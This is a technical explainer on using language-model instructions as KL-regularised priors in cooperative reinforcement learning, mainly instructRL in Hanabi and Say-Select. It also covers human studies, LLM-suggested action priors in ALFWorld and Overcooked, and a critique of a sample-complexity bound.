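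If the Q-values are equal, the greedy rule selects the instructed action at every λ above zero, since even a tiny bonus breaks the tie. The soft optimum selects it with probability 73% whatever the value of λ, because only the prior odds of e to 1 remain in the formula.

### Why a convention can outlast the penalty

Q-values in a coordination game depend on what the partner does, and the partner is learning too. If Bob's Q-values in Say-Select are nearly equal at the start, the prior leads him to mostly take the ball whose number he hears. The two players then reinforce this association as they would one that arose by chance, and soon the reward alone is enough to keep them using the obvious convention.

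A simpler game shows how strong the prior's initial bias has to be. An agent and its partner each choose between a colour convention and a rank convention, and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the partner chooses colour with probability q, the agent's expected score is q for colour and 1 − q for rank. Without a prior, the agent should choose colour when q is above 0.5. A bonus of 0.15 for colour lowers this threshold to 0.425, because the agent then chooses colour when q + 0.15 > 1 − q.

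Two partners who both start at q = 0.45 would therefore settle on rank without the prior and on colour with it. Once they both choose colour nearly every time, colour is worth almost 1 and rank almost 0, so removing the bonus would change nothing. But if they had started at q = 0.3, the bonus would have had to exceed 0.4 to lead them to colour. A weak prior can sway learners who are still undecided, but it can't easily change a choice they have already settled on.

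Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, analyse this using basins of attraction. A convention's basin is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to that convention. They studied agents that see a small sample of how an existing group behaves, such as which side of the road its members drive on. Their theorem covers a simple learning process in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. Setting the initial policies to match the sample never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, enlarges it for some samples, and leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. The theorem requires that a player's incentive to follow a convention grows as its partner follows it more consistently, which is true of the colour-and-rank game.

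A permanent influence on the agents lacks this guarantee, because it can create new equilibria. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's example, five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that made the same choice. The group is stable when all five choose A or all five choose B. If one agent is forced to always choose A, the other four can stay at B indefinitely, a split that would not be stable if all five could choose freely. Annealing the weight to zero rules out such outcomes in the final policy. The danger may be small in practice, as a constant weight still led to suitable conventions in their experiments.

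Hu and Sadigh probably helped their Hanabi agents by starting from one trained by off-belief learning. That agent hints colours and ranks about equally often and has no conventions of its own. In the colour-and-rank game, this corresponds to starting near q = 0.5, where a small bonus is enough. Hu and Sadigh note that the even mixture of hints made regularisation easier.

They also tested adding the prior only after training. They took agents that had finished ordinary Q-learning, added λ log p to their Q-values without further training, and paired them with instructQ agents. The average score rose at best from 21.13 to 21.30 with rank-instructed partners, and from 21.86 to 22.04 with colour-instructed ones. In self-play, the agents' scores fell steadily as λ increased. The bonus could override their Q-values, but it couldn't correct them, because they were still estimates for the partner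 the agents had trained with.

However, Bakhtin and colleagues found that Diplomacy agents that started with a policy learned from human games, and then trained without a penalty, still drifted away from the equilibria that people use. Diplomacy is partly competitive, so players have more reasons to abandon a convention than they do in Hanabi. An annealed prior is best suited to conventions that neither partner would gain by abandoning on their own.

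### Breaking ties and paying for preferences

An instruction can also ask for something that lowers the return even when everyone follows it. Suppose warehouse robots can keep left or right in the corridors, and either works if they all do the same. An instruction to keep left only needs to influence early training. But suppose the instruction is to take the long way round the packing area to avoid disturbing the staff, and each detour lowers the robot's return by 0.10 whatever the other robots do. As in the table above, the robot will take the detour at first, then go back to the short route once the bonus drops below 0.10. A designer who wants to keep the detour has to hold λ high enough permanently or put the preference into the reward.

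Keeping λ high permanently can also preserve mistakes in the prior. In Say-Select, Bob should quit when Alice repeats a number, but his prior still favours the ball with that number. Quitting is worth 0 and taking the ball again loses a point. At λ = 0.25, the reward outweighs the prior as long as the log-prior gap is below 1/0.25 = 4, so the model must rate the repeated digit no more than about 55 times as probable as "0", the action for quitting. If it rated the digit 100 times as probable, the prior's bonus for taking the ball would be 0.25 × ln 100 ≈ 1.15, which exceeds the one-point penalty, and Bob could no longer learn to quit reliably.

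Ties are so easy to break because the best policy can change abruptly while the values of actions change smoothly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves this for a single agent that maximises a discounted reward. If the reward changes by at most δ, the Q-values of the best policy change by at most δ/(1 − γ). But if two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one strictly better. Xu applies this to language models that can give a correct answer in several formats or at different lengths. A small bonus for one format, or a small penalty on length, can switch the model's behaviour completely.

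Xu describes the KL penalty in language model training as another tie-breaker, which guides training to the optimal policy closest to the original model. The instruction-based prior does the same in instructRL. When λ is very small, the soft-optimal policy takes only actions that are tied for best, with probabilities proportional to the prior, which gives the 73% in the example. In a coordination game, these unequal probabilities then break the tie. If one partner in the colour-and-rank game chooses colour 73% of the time, colour is already worth 0.46 more than rank to the other.

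Errors in the Q-values can also break ties. Towards the end of the instructQ schedule, the bonus is only 0.0094, so an error of 0.01 in the difference between two Q-values can override it. The soft optimum also becomes more sensitive to these errors as λ shrinks. If every Q-value changes by at most δ, the odds between two actions change by a factor of at most exp(2δ/λ). For δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.14 at λ = 0.15 and 8.4 at λ = 0.0094.

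Xu proves a related result for entropy regularisation, which is the KL penalty with a uniform prior. This regularisation makes the policy respond smoothly to the reward, but also makes its behaviour more random. Annealing gradually removes this stability. The loss does little harm if a convention has by then created a large gap in Q-values, but it can matter wherever two actions still have similar Q-values.

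### How much return the penalty can cost

The most return that the regularised optimum can lose follows from a short argument. Let π* be a policy with the highest possible expected return, and let π_λ now stand for the policy that maximises J(π) − λ K(π) over the whole game. Since π_λ is at least as good as π* on that objective,

J(π_λ) − λ K(π_λ) ≥ J(π*) − λ K(π*).

Rearranging this gives

J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ [ K(π*) − K(π_λ) ] ≤ λ K(π*).

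The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. For a single decision, K(π*) equals KL(π*‖p), so the agent gives up at most λ KL(π*‖p).

If there are several optimal policies, the inequality holds for each of them, and the one closest to the prior gives the tightest bound. A prior that matched one of Say-Select's optimal conventions would not reduce reward at any λ. The bound is useless if the prior gives zero probability to an action that every optimal policy takes, because the divergence is then infinite.

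The full bound is quite loose for Hanabi. In the example where the partner has just hinted two red cards, the best move might be to play one of them. The prior gives this move a probability of 0.116, so at λ = 0.15 the bound allows a loss of 0.15 × 2.15 ≈ 0.32 points on this decision alone. Most of this allowance comes from the prior being spread over 20 actions, and it would be about the same for any decisive policy.

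The greedy rule has a tighter limit on this loss. It selects a worse action only if the bonus makes up the difference, so one choice can lose at most λβ. In instructQ, this is 0.15 points at the start of training and 0.0094 at the end, if each card played is worth one point. If the partner's policy stays fixed, an agent that makes 30 decisions in a game can lose at most 4.5 points at the initial weight and 0.28 at the final one.

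None of these limits covers a failure to find the optimum. Two agents can get stuck with a poor convention that neither can improve alone, and the penalty might lead them there. There is no sign of this in the Hanabi scores. Hu and Sadigh report average self-play scores of 23.96 for ordinary Q-learning, 23.78 for instructQ with the colour instruction and 23.92 for instructQ with the rank instruction. Ordinary PPO averaged 24.25, and instructPPO averaged 24.25 with the colour instruction and 24.10 with the rank instruction.

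## What instructed training achieved in Say-Select and Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh first tried instructRL in Say-Select, the game in which Alice names numbers and Bob picks up balls. They gave only Bob an instruction, and Alice learned her half of the convention from the reward. Ordinary Q-learning had given the numbers arbitrary meanings, but all ten runs with the instruction reached the obvious convention.

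Chance can't explain this result, because a run that picked one of the 120 assignments at random would find the obvious one less than 1% of the time. But ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. A method that works in 74% of runs would still succeed ten times in a row in about one experiment out of twenty. The game is also so tiny that Bob's whole policy fits in a table of 25 cells, one for each pair of numbers he may have heard last.

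*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* is the closest thing to an independent check. In that paper, a different language model wrote its own instructions, eventually including one for Bob to copy Alice's number.

### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a much harder test. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. A card is playable only if it comes next in its colour, so at the start only the 1s are playable. In the two-player game, each player sees the partner's five cards but not their own.

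On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Giving a hint uses one token, and discarding a card returns one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the game ends when the deck runs out, and the score is the number of cards in the stacks, at most 25.

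Hints have to tell a player both which cards to play and which to keep. Suppose the partner holds the last red 3 while the red stack is still at 1. If the partner discards it, the red stack can never get past 2 and the team loses three points. A hint of "red" or "3" could serve as a warning, but the partner might take it as a request to play the card, and the team would then lose a life as well as the card.

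Giving each type of hint its own meaning avoids this confusion. In the colour-based strategy, a colour hint means "play this" and a rank hint means "save this". The rank-based strategy reverses these meanings.

Such a convention lets a hint convey much more than its literal meaning. Suppose a player learns on the first turn, when only 1s are playable, that one of their cards is blue. Only three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so with no other information, playing the card would fail about 70% of the time. Under the colour-based strategy, the hint also means that the card is playable, so it must be a 1.

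Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this difference in *The Convention Gap*. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards alone, then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average of these probabilities. In 425 games from the online platform hanab.live, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted from the literal information. This gap doesn't prove there was a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards also produces a gap.

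The community on that platform teaches its members a written system of conventions. Fukushima and Puphal split the gap by situation and found that it was 40.9 points for cards played right after a colour hint and 20.1 points for those played right after a rank hint. These players evidently use both types of hint as play signals, and colour hints more strongly. Of Hu and Sadigh's two instructions, the colour one is therefore closer to what this community does, though neither matches it exactly.

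### Scores close to the baselines

All the Hanabi agents, including the uninstructed baselines, started from the same agent, which was trained with the first level of off-belief learning. Hu and Sadigh say it plays only cards known to be safe. They chose it because it can already play, which saves computing time, and because separate runs that start from it end up with the same policy.

Later measurements mostly support their description. Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of only 1.6 points for the released level-1 agent, which suggests that it uses almost no conventions. It takes some risks, as the cards it played had an average literal failure probability of 7.8%. It may also favour rank hints over colour hints. Fukushima and Puphal found that 37% of its plays came right after a rank hint for that card and 18% right after a colour hint. A rank hint is often more useful when taken literally,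 since any 1 is playable at the start of the game.

Hu and Sadigh trained three agents with each method. The table gives their average scores in self-play and in cross-play between runs of the same method.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
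| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

The instruction lowered self-play scores by at most 0.18 points. It didn't make agents from separate runs more compatible, because the uninstructed agents already scored as well with each other as the instructed ones did. In 2020, self-play agents trained without a common starting point had averaged only 2.52 in cross-play. The common starting point probably accounts for most of this difference. The instruction's remaining effect was on which strategy the agents learned.

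### Whether the agents follow their instructions

Hu and Sadigh recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and counted how often each action followed another. The plain Q-learning agent used both colour and rank hints to get its partner to play a card. Each instructed agent relied heavily on the type of hint named in its instruction.

These counts show only that one action tends to follow another. An agent might play a card after a colour hint for some other reason. So Hu and Sadigh also checked what the agent knew about each card when playing it, whether from hints or from counting the visible cards. All agents knew something about the card in at least 98% of plays. The colour-instructed agents relied much more on knowing the colour, and the rank-instructed agents on knowing the rank.

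Together with the scores, this is good evidence that the hints acquired the intended meaning. A player who knows only that a card is blue usually can't tell whether it is playable. An agent that often plays such cards and still averages about 24 points must be inferring more from the hint than the card's colour.

The evidence covers only the half of each strategy that concerns playing cards. Neither instruction mentions saving cards, and neither analysis tests whether the agents use the other type of hint for that. All of the agents also focus on hinting and playing the newest card in the hand. The instructions don't mention this habit, so a person who has read them still has to discover it during the game.

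### Damaged priors and late additions

Hu and Sadigh also randomly flipped a share of the 3,852 yes/no answers in a correct prior, trained new instructQ agents with the altered prior, and paired them with agents trained on the original. Scores did not drop noticeably until more than 10–15% of the answers were flipped.

This is more impressive than it may seem, because slightly more than half of the "yes" answers in the damaged prior are wrong. A correct prior contains 566 "yes" answers and 3,286 "no" answers, so flipping 15% of them at random removes about 85 correct "yes" answers and adds about 493 false ones.

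The agents can tolerate the errors because they don't consistently favour any particular wrong action. An instructed action still has an 85% chance of a "yes", compared with 15% for any other action, so on average it keeps 70% of its original advantage. Many of the false answers also favour moves that are bad under any convention, such as playing a card that nobody has hinted, and the agents learn from the reward to avoid these.

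With more noise, the rank agents drifted from their original strategy sooner than the colour agents, though their scores levelled off higher. Hu and Sadigh suggest that the learning algorithm, the starting policy or the annealing schedule may be responsible.

A language model's errors are less random. With the simpler instruction wording, for instance, nearly all the errors in the colour version came after rank hints. Agents trained with this prior scored 23.75 when paired with the original colour agents, which scored 23.80 among themselves. For rank, the figures were 23.71 and 23.77. Neither experiment tests a model that consistently misinterprets the instruction. If a model treated "colour" as "rank" in every question, its prior would be as consistent as the correct one and would presumably lead the agents to the wrong convention with an equally high score.

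Adding the prior to already trained Q-learning agents raised their scores with instructed partners by less than 0.2 points, even with the best λ. Each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gains are hardly larger than the noise, and choosing λ after seeing the scores inflates them. The agents still scored below the 23.8 that instructed agents reach with each other, by about 1.8 points with colour-instructed partners and 2.5 points with rank-instructed ones.

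### Ten people, thirty games

In the human study, Hu and Sadigh asked ten people to play one game with each of three partners, in random order. One partner was the plain Q-learning agent. The other two were instructQ agents, one trained with the colour instruction and one with the rank instruction. Participants read the instruction for one of these two agents before playing with it, but not for the other.

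| Partner | Instruction shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|
| InstructQ | 18.70 points, 1 of 10 games lost | 7.80 points, 6 of 10 games lost |
| Q-learning | not tested | 9.80 points, 5 of 10 games lost |

The averages are so far apart mainly because a lost game scores 0. Excluding lost games, the average is 20.8 with the instruction (nine games), 19.5 without it (four games) and 19.6 with the Q-learning agent (five games). People who finished a game scored about the same in all three conditions, so reading the instruction helped mostly by keeping players from losing all three lives.

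Ten games per condition is a small sample. If the games are independent, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06 for one lost game against six. The average scores differ more clearly, by 10.9 points with a standard error of about 3.9. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants also gave an average of 6.0 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied the instruction they had read, and 6.2 to the statement that the instruction helped them. They found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy after reading the instruction, although both conditions used the same two policies.

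People did badly without the instruction, when they had to guess both which hints an agent favoured and habits such as its focus on the newest card. The agents all started from the same policy and share those habits, which may explain why the plain Q-learning agent still averaged 21 to 22 points with the instructed agents, even though they favoured different hints.

Older games between people and programs suggest that people's guesses fail less often when their partner chooses hints by reasoning about intent. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 Hanabi games in which 228 participants played with one of three rule-based programs. Two of the programs reason about intent when choosing hints, and the third, called Outer, doesn't. People chose cards with about the same literal failure probability, 38–41%, with all three programs. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer, but as low as 14.4%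 with an intent-based program. The difference also appeared when the same people played with different programs.

People apparently took similar risks whether or not the hints justified them. If each play had an independent 34.4% chance of failing, the third failure would come after about nine plays on average, compared with about 21 at 14.4%. Hu and Sadigh's uninformed participants may also have lost their lives in the game by acting on a meaning that the agent's hints didn't have.

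### What the instruction contributed

The study compares the same two instructed policies with and without an explanation, so the increase from 7.80 to 18.70 is evidence that telling people the convention helps, not that instructed training alone produces a better partner. Without the explanation, the instructed agents scored two points lower than the plain Q-learning agent, but the sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful.

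The main weakness is the empty cell in the table. Hu and Sadigh didn't tell anyone the plain agent's strategy, so the comparison between 18.70 and 9.80 mixes the effect of training with the effect of people knowing their partner's strategy. A researcher could have studied the plain agent's games and written a short guide, saying for instance that hints of either type usually point to a card to play, most often the newest one. If people with this guide had scored 18 points with the plain agent, the instruction would have been useful only as an explanation. If they had still lost half of their games, the likely problem would be the agent's mixed use of hints, and training an agent to keep to one type would be useful in itself.

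The study also didn't have people play with the off-belief-learning agent that all the others started from. That agent interprets hints almost literally, so people might have played well with it without any explanation. Ordinary Q-learning may even have made it a worse partner for people by adding conventions they didn't know.

Instructed training still has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the missing cell, because the strategy is described before the agent is trained. The trainer can choose a strategy that can be stated briefly, tell the human partner about it, and get an agent that roughly fits the description. With an uninstructed agent, someone has to analyse the finished policy, which may have no short description. Instructions also let the trainer choose between conventions, and both the colour and the rank agents played about as well as the baselines.

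A one-sentence instruction can't replace everything that experienced players know. Fukushima and Puphal found that about 4% of the plays in human games came right after a hint that had touched a different card. These plays failed less often than the literal information predicted, by 61 points after colour hints and 41 after rank hints. For off-belief-learning agents at the fifth level, the highest in the comparison, the gaps were 14 and 10 points. Hu and Sadigh's instruction is to play "those specific cards" that the partner has hinted, so the agent's prior discourages this kind of play. A skilled human partner might expect an indirect hint to work unless they have read the instruction.

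There seems to be no published replication of the human study or the Hanabi training. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) discuss instructRL but do not rerun it. They object that its prior depends only on the other player's actions and on hand-written instructions. Their agent reads the whole game state and the available actions as text, and learns by self-play without instructions. Nobody has to write instructions for this agent, but nobody can use them to choose which convention it learns.

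### Partners from other methods

High cross-play between runs of one method doesn't guarantee good play with other partners. Hu and Sadigh treat it as a precondition for coordinating with people, but their plain Q-learning agents scored 23.77 across runs and only 9.80 with people. Sudhakar and colleagues found the same problem when they paired different types of agents. In two-player games, their text-based agents scored about 23.7 with each other and off-belief-learning agents about 24.1, but mixed pairs of the two types scored only about 10 to 11. Off-belief-learning agents paired with ordinary self-play agents scored about 3 to 5.

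These results made common test partners desirable. Dizdarević and colleagues' Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge pairs each new agent with two programs trained to play like the people on hanab.live. They keep these programs on a server so that nobody can train against them, and allow each entrant 1,000 games. The table shows the first results for two players.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
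| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of human players | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play (PPO) | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Imitation of human players | 2.12 |

The human-like programs average 22.76 points with each other. Off-belief learning came within two points of that without any human games or description of the conventions. That makes it a serious rival to instructed training, which is not on the leaderboard. But the test partners imitate players who share one system of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with real people are still needed to validate these partners.

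The two entries for DeepSeek-R1, a language model, also test the effect of telling a player the conventions. This time the program received the description, and its partner already followed the conventions. In the two-player game, the average score rose from 5.43 to 9.91, but the median stayed at 0, so at least half of the games still ended in a loss. With three players, the average rose only from 14.38 to 14.62. Each average comes from only 100 games, and scores jump between 0 and about 20, so it is uncertain by roughly one point. The two-player gain is therefore probably real, but the three-player gain may be due to chance.

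The difference from the human study is unsurprising, because Hu and Sadigh's participants only had to apply a one-sentence instruction and knew that their partner had been trained on it, while DeepSeek-R1 had to apply a collection of techniques without any training in the game.

### Adapting during the game

A partner can also work out the convention by watching. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that does this in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver meals together. The method starts with recorded games between varied programs. A neural network compresses stretches of play into short numerical codes from which it can predict a player's next actions. A clustering algorithm then sorts the codes into a handful of strategy types, and the agent learns how to respond to each type.

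During a game with a new partner, the agent keeps a weight for each strategy type. After every action by the partner, it multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that this type gave to the action and η is a learning rate. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. At η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. It then replaces each weight w with

(1 − α)w + α/K,

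where K is the number of types and α is a small number. The agent responds to whichever type has the highest weight.

The last step lets the agent follow a partner who changes strategy. Suppose there are two partner types, and each action is four times as probable under one type as under the other. After ten actions that fit the first type, Bayes' rule alone would put the odds at about a million to one in its favor, and reversing them would take eleven contrary actions. With α = 0.1, neither type's weight can fall below 0.05. If the action probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, two contrary actions then put the second type ahead.

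In the paper's study, 119 online participants each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents, one of which learned from the same kind of generated partners but didn't identify strategy types. The study was much larger than Hu and Sadigh's, and nobody had to explain anything to the participants. But the agent can adapt only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. In tests with other programs, it also did worse than a simpler agent in a kitchen where each player has separate duties.

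Learning a partner's strategy by observation takes time and mistakes. A misunderstanding in Overcooked wastes a few seconds, but three wrong plays in Hanabi end the game with a score of zero, so an agreement before the first move is much more valuable in Hanabi. An instruction could also settle the main convention while adaptation handles the habits it leaves out, but neither study tests this.

### When every partner has its own "natural" convention

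Language models can still need an explicit agreement, even though they have all learned from human text. Hayler and colleagues found that they often don't fall back on the same common sense. In the researchers' game with the cat, the dog and the light, models called opposite codes natural and lost points they could have secured by removing the wall.

The models' choices also changed with details that have no effect on the rewards. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of a light that was on or off. Some models that wrote a complete strategy as code matched the signals to the animals in alphabetical order. This fails if one partner reads the rules in German, where the order is reversed because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

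GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75% without this information. Instead, it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so its partner couldn't use the light to work out which animal it was. The model behaved as if it and its copy shared a convention, although they had none.

Hayler and colleagues saw similar failures in a small version of Hanabi. In a common one, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player who gave it had meant something else. Hu and Sadigh's instruction resolves this kind of ambiguity in advance. In the full game, clashing conventions may matter less than skill. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports that cross-play scores between different language models rise smoothly with the models' strength.

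As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all players the same short text of general principles, instructing them to avoid any action that relies on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With this text in the prompt, the models consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. Failure rates fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But the text also led the models to keep choosing the safe option in games where the partners could have built up a convention as they played.

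Such a text can serve for many games because it doesn't pick a convention for any of them. An instruction in the style of Hu and Sadigh, such as "switch the light on for a cat", would get two players who both followed it 10 points instead of 5 in this game, but it would be useless in the next one.

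## Using a language model's suggestions to learn faster

InstructRL uses its prior to choose between strategies that earn about the same return. A prior can also help when one strategy is clearly better but the agent would take too long to find it. In ALFWorld's household tasks, such as putting a phone on an armchair, the agent earns 1 point when it succeeds and nothing before then. An agent that acts at random will rarely earn that point, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A language model can suggest looking for the phone first.

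The objective is the same as before, but the prior now includes knowledge of how to do the task. An agent that follows bad advice fails the task, so the reward can reveal the prior's mistakes, which it can't do when the choice is between conventions.

### Learning from five suggestions

Yan and colleagues built three learning algorithms around a language model that they left unchanged. One, DQN-Prior, is a form of Q-learning with a neural network. It chooses actions by the sampling method described earlier, which takes k suggestions from the language model, usually five, and weighs them by their Q-values. The model's prior affects the choice because an action suggested three times has three chances of being selected.

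The candidates also limit the learning target, which becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to the k candidates at the next situation s′.

Ordinary Q-learning searches all the legal actions for the one with the highest estimated value. Searching only the language model's shorter list saves exploration and also reduces overestimation, a common error. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and the learning target passes the excess back to earlier steps. If 50 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.22 too high on average. With five actions, the excess is about 0.12.

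In ALFWorld, DQN-Prior learned tasks on which ordinary deep Q-learning made little progress. The benefit isn't limited to tasks with long lists of actions. Yan and colleagues also tested Frozen Lake, in which an agent with at most four actions crosses a grid without falling into holes, and a text version of Overcooked with a single cook and at most eight actions. Acting on one suggestion from the language model at each step was not enough to cross the lake or make a salad, but DQN-Prior learned both tasks, and did so faster than the methods without a prior.

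### The claim of 90% fewer samples

The largest saving that Yan and colleagues report comes from offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything itself. If it overestimates an action that is missing from the records, it never finds out. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by adding a penalty to the loss:

β [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

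Here a is the recorded action, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers all legal actions a′. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of actions in general and raises the value of the recorded one. CQL-Prior restricts both the sum and the learning target to the language model's k candidates.

The table gives the average reward for making a salad in Overcooked, by number of recorded steps. The agent earns 0.2 for each of two chopped ingredients and 1 for delivering the dish, and loses 0.001 per step, so a perfect score is just under 1.4. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions.

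| Method | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CQL | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.57 | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| DQN-Prior | 0.98 | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| CQL-Prior | 1.01 | 1.19 | – | – | – |

With 12,000 steps, CQL still only chopped the ingredients, while CQL-Prior often delivered the salad after learning from 1,000. The figure of over 90% comes from this comparison, which covers a single task, and the two methods don't reach the same level. If a failed attempt earns about 0.32, CQL-Prior's score of 1.01 means that it delivered roughly two-thirds of the salads, whereas CQL with 24,000 steps delivered nearly all of them. Nobody ran CQL-Prior on the larger datasets, so the table doesn't show whether the restricted list of actions would eventually limit its performance.

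CQL is also a weak baseline here. Behaviour cloning scored 0.91 with 4,000 steps, so the records must contain a good deal of competent play. CQL-Prior did slightly better with about 75% less data. In ALFWorld, CQL-Prior reached 0.80, compared with 0.31 for behaviour cloning and 0.03 for CQL. The prior clearly helps, but how much data it saves depends a lot on the baseline.

These counts don't include the text the language model generates. Generating five texts per situation is worthwhile if each recorded step comes from a real robot, but it may not be if the steps come from a simulator that runs thousands of times faster than the model.

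### When the right action is missing

If a language model suggests the right action 20% of the time, the chance that k independent suggestions all miss it is 0.8ᵏ, or 33% for k = 5, 11% for k = 10 and 3.5% for k = 15. In a household task, the agent can often look around and draw new suggestions at the next step, so a miss may delay it only a little. In a game where a wrong move is final, a miss could make the agent fail the whole episode.

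Q-values also drop when the model's suggestions omit the best action. If that action has a value of 1, all others have a value of 0, and the suggestions include it in 67% of draws, the learning target for reaching that situation averages 0.67. The agent learns how much reward it can get when limited to the model's suggestions, which may be less than it could get by choosing from all actions.

If the language model never suggests the right action, the agent never tries it and can't learn its value, even with more samples or training. Hu and Sadigh's yes/no prior avoids this problem because it never rules out a legal action.

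Yan and colleagues trained agents with five suggestions from Qwen-1.5 7B, then tested them with different numbers of suggestions (k) from the same model. The table shows how often the agents completed pick-and-place tasks in ALFWorld at each k.

| Suggestions per step | DQN-Prior, training tasks | DQN-Prior, new tasks | CQL-Prior, training tasks | CQL-Prior, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 19% | 4% |
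| 5 | 62% | 38% | 80% | 46% |
| 10 | 77% | 42% | 81% | 50% |
| 15 | 65% | 42% | 77% | 50% |

Most of the gain comes from moving from one suggestion to five. Moving from 10 to 15 lowers performance on the training tasks from 77% to 65%. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer list brings in actions the Q-network has never seen, whose values it can badly misestimate. This is plausible, but each set has fewer than 30 tasks, so the drop is about three tasks.

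The learned Q-values also work with other language models. Qwen-1.5 4B completed none of the tasks on its own, but it completed 46% of the training tasks when DQN-Prior's Q-network chose from ten of Qwen's suggestions. A designer could therefore train with a large model and use a smaller one afterwards, though DQN-Prior always needs some language model to propose actions.

Yan and colleagues' PPO version, GFlan-Prior, uses Flan-T5 small, a language model with under a billion parameters, as its policy. The policy learns from the reward while a KL penalty pulls it towards the larger model. The loss has the same form as instructPPO's, except that it uses five sampled suggestions in place of the full prior. Taken literally, this makes the divergence infinite whenever the policy gives any probability to an action outside those five, so a working version must smooth the estimate somehow. GFlan-Prior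 clearly outperformed the same training without the penalty and did about as well as DQN-Prior, but it was more sensitive to the choice of λ.

### How many episodes a good prior should save

An agent should have less to learn if its prior is close to the best policy. In *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to prove this with an algorithm called LINVIT. It applies to problems small enough for the agent to count how often each action leads to each situation. These problems have S situations, A actions and H steps per episode.

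LINVIT uses these counts to estimate how the environment behaves. It then calculates two Q-values for each action, an optimistic one that adds a bonus for uncertainty and a pessimistic one that subtracts the bonus. In most steps, the agent follows the policy that maximises the same KL-regularised objective as before, with the optimistic values as Q and the language model's policy as the prior. With probability 1/H, it instead takes the action whose optimistic and pessimistic values are furthest apart, because it has the most to learn about that action.

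The theorem assumes that the KL divergence of the best policy from the prior, summed over an episode, is at most ε_LLM. To get within ε of the best return with high probability, the designer sets

λ = ε / (2 ε_LLM)

and runs T episodes, where T is a constant times H⁶SA⁴/ε² and a logarithmic factor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of samples is proportional to the divergence between the best policy and the prior. But T as they state it contains no such divergence. By that formula, an excellent prior and a terrible one need equally many episodes.

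Their appendix explains the discrepancy. It splits the lost return into two parts. One is the most that the penalty itself can cost, which is λ ε_LLM by the same argument as for instructRL, and the chosen λ makes this ε/2. The other part comes from incomplete learning and is at most B/(Tλ), where B collects H⁶SA⁴ and the remaining factors. Substituting λ turns this into 2B ε_LLM/(Tε). For it to be no more than ε/2 as well, T must be at least

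4B ε_LLM / ε².

So the appendix supports the claim in the text, and the stated T mistakenly omits the factor ε_LLM. The uncertainty bonus contains another slip. It is printed as the larger of 2H and a term that shrinks with experience, so it can never fall below 2H, but it must shrink for the explanation beside it to hold. The proof needs some repair before it can count as a firm guarantee.

λ is useful because the KL penalty keeps the best policy from changing abruptly. An error of size x in the Q-values can make the agent lose about x without the penalty, but with it the loss on the regularised objective grows with x²/λ, which is much smaller once the errors are small compared with λ. A larger λ therefore speeds up learning, and a good prior lets the designer use one.

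Suppose an episode has 30 decisions with 50 possible actions each, and the best policy always takes one particular action at each decision. The best policy's divergence from a uniform prior is then 30 × ln 50 ≈ 117 nats. A language model that gives the right action a probability of 0.5 at each decision reduces this to 30 × ln 2 ≈ 21 nats, so learning takes about 5.6 times fewer episodes under the corrected formula.

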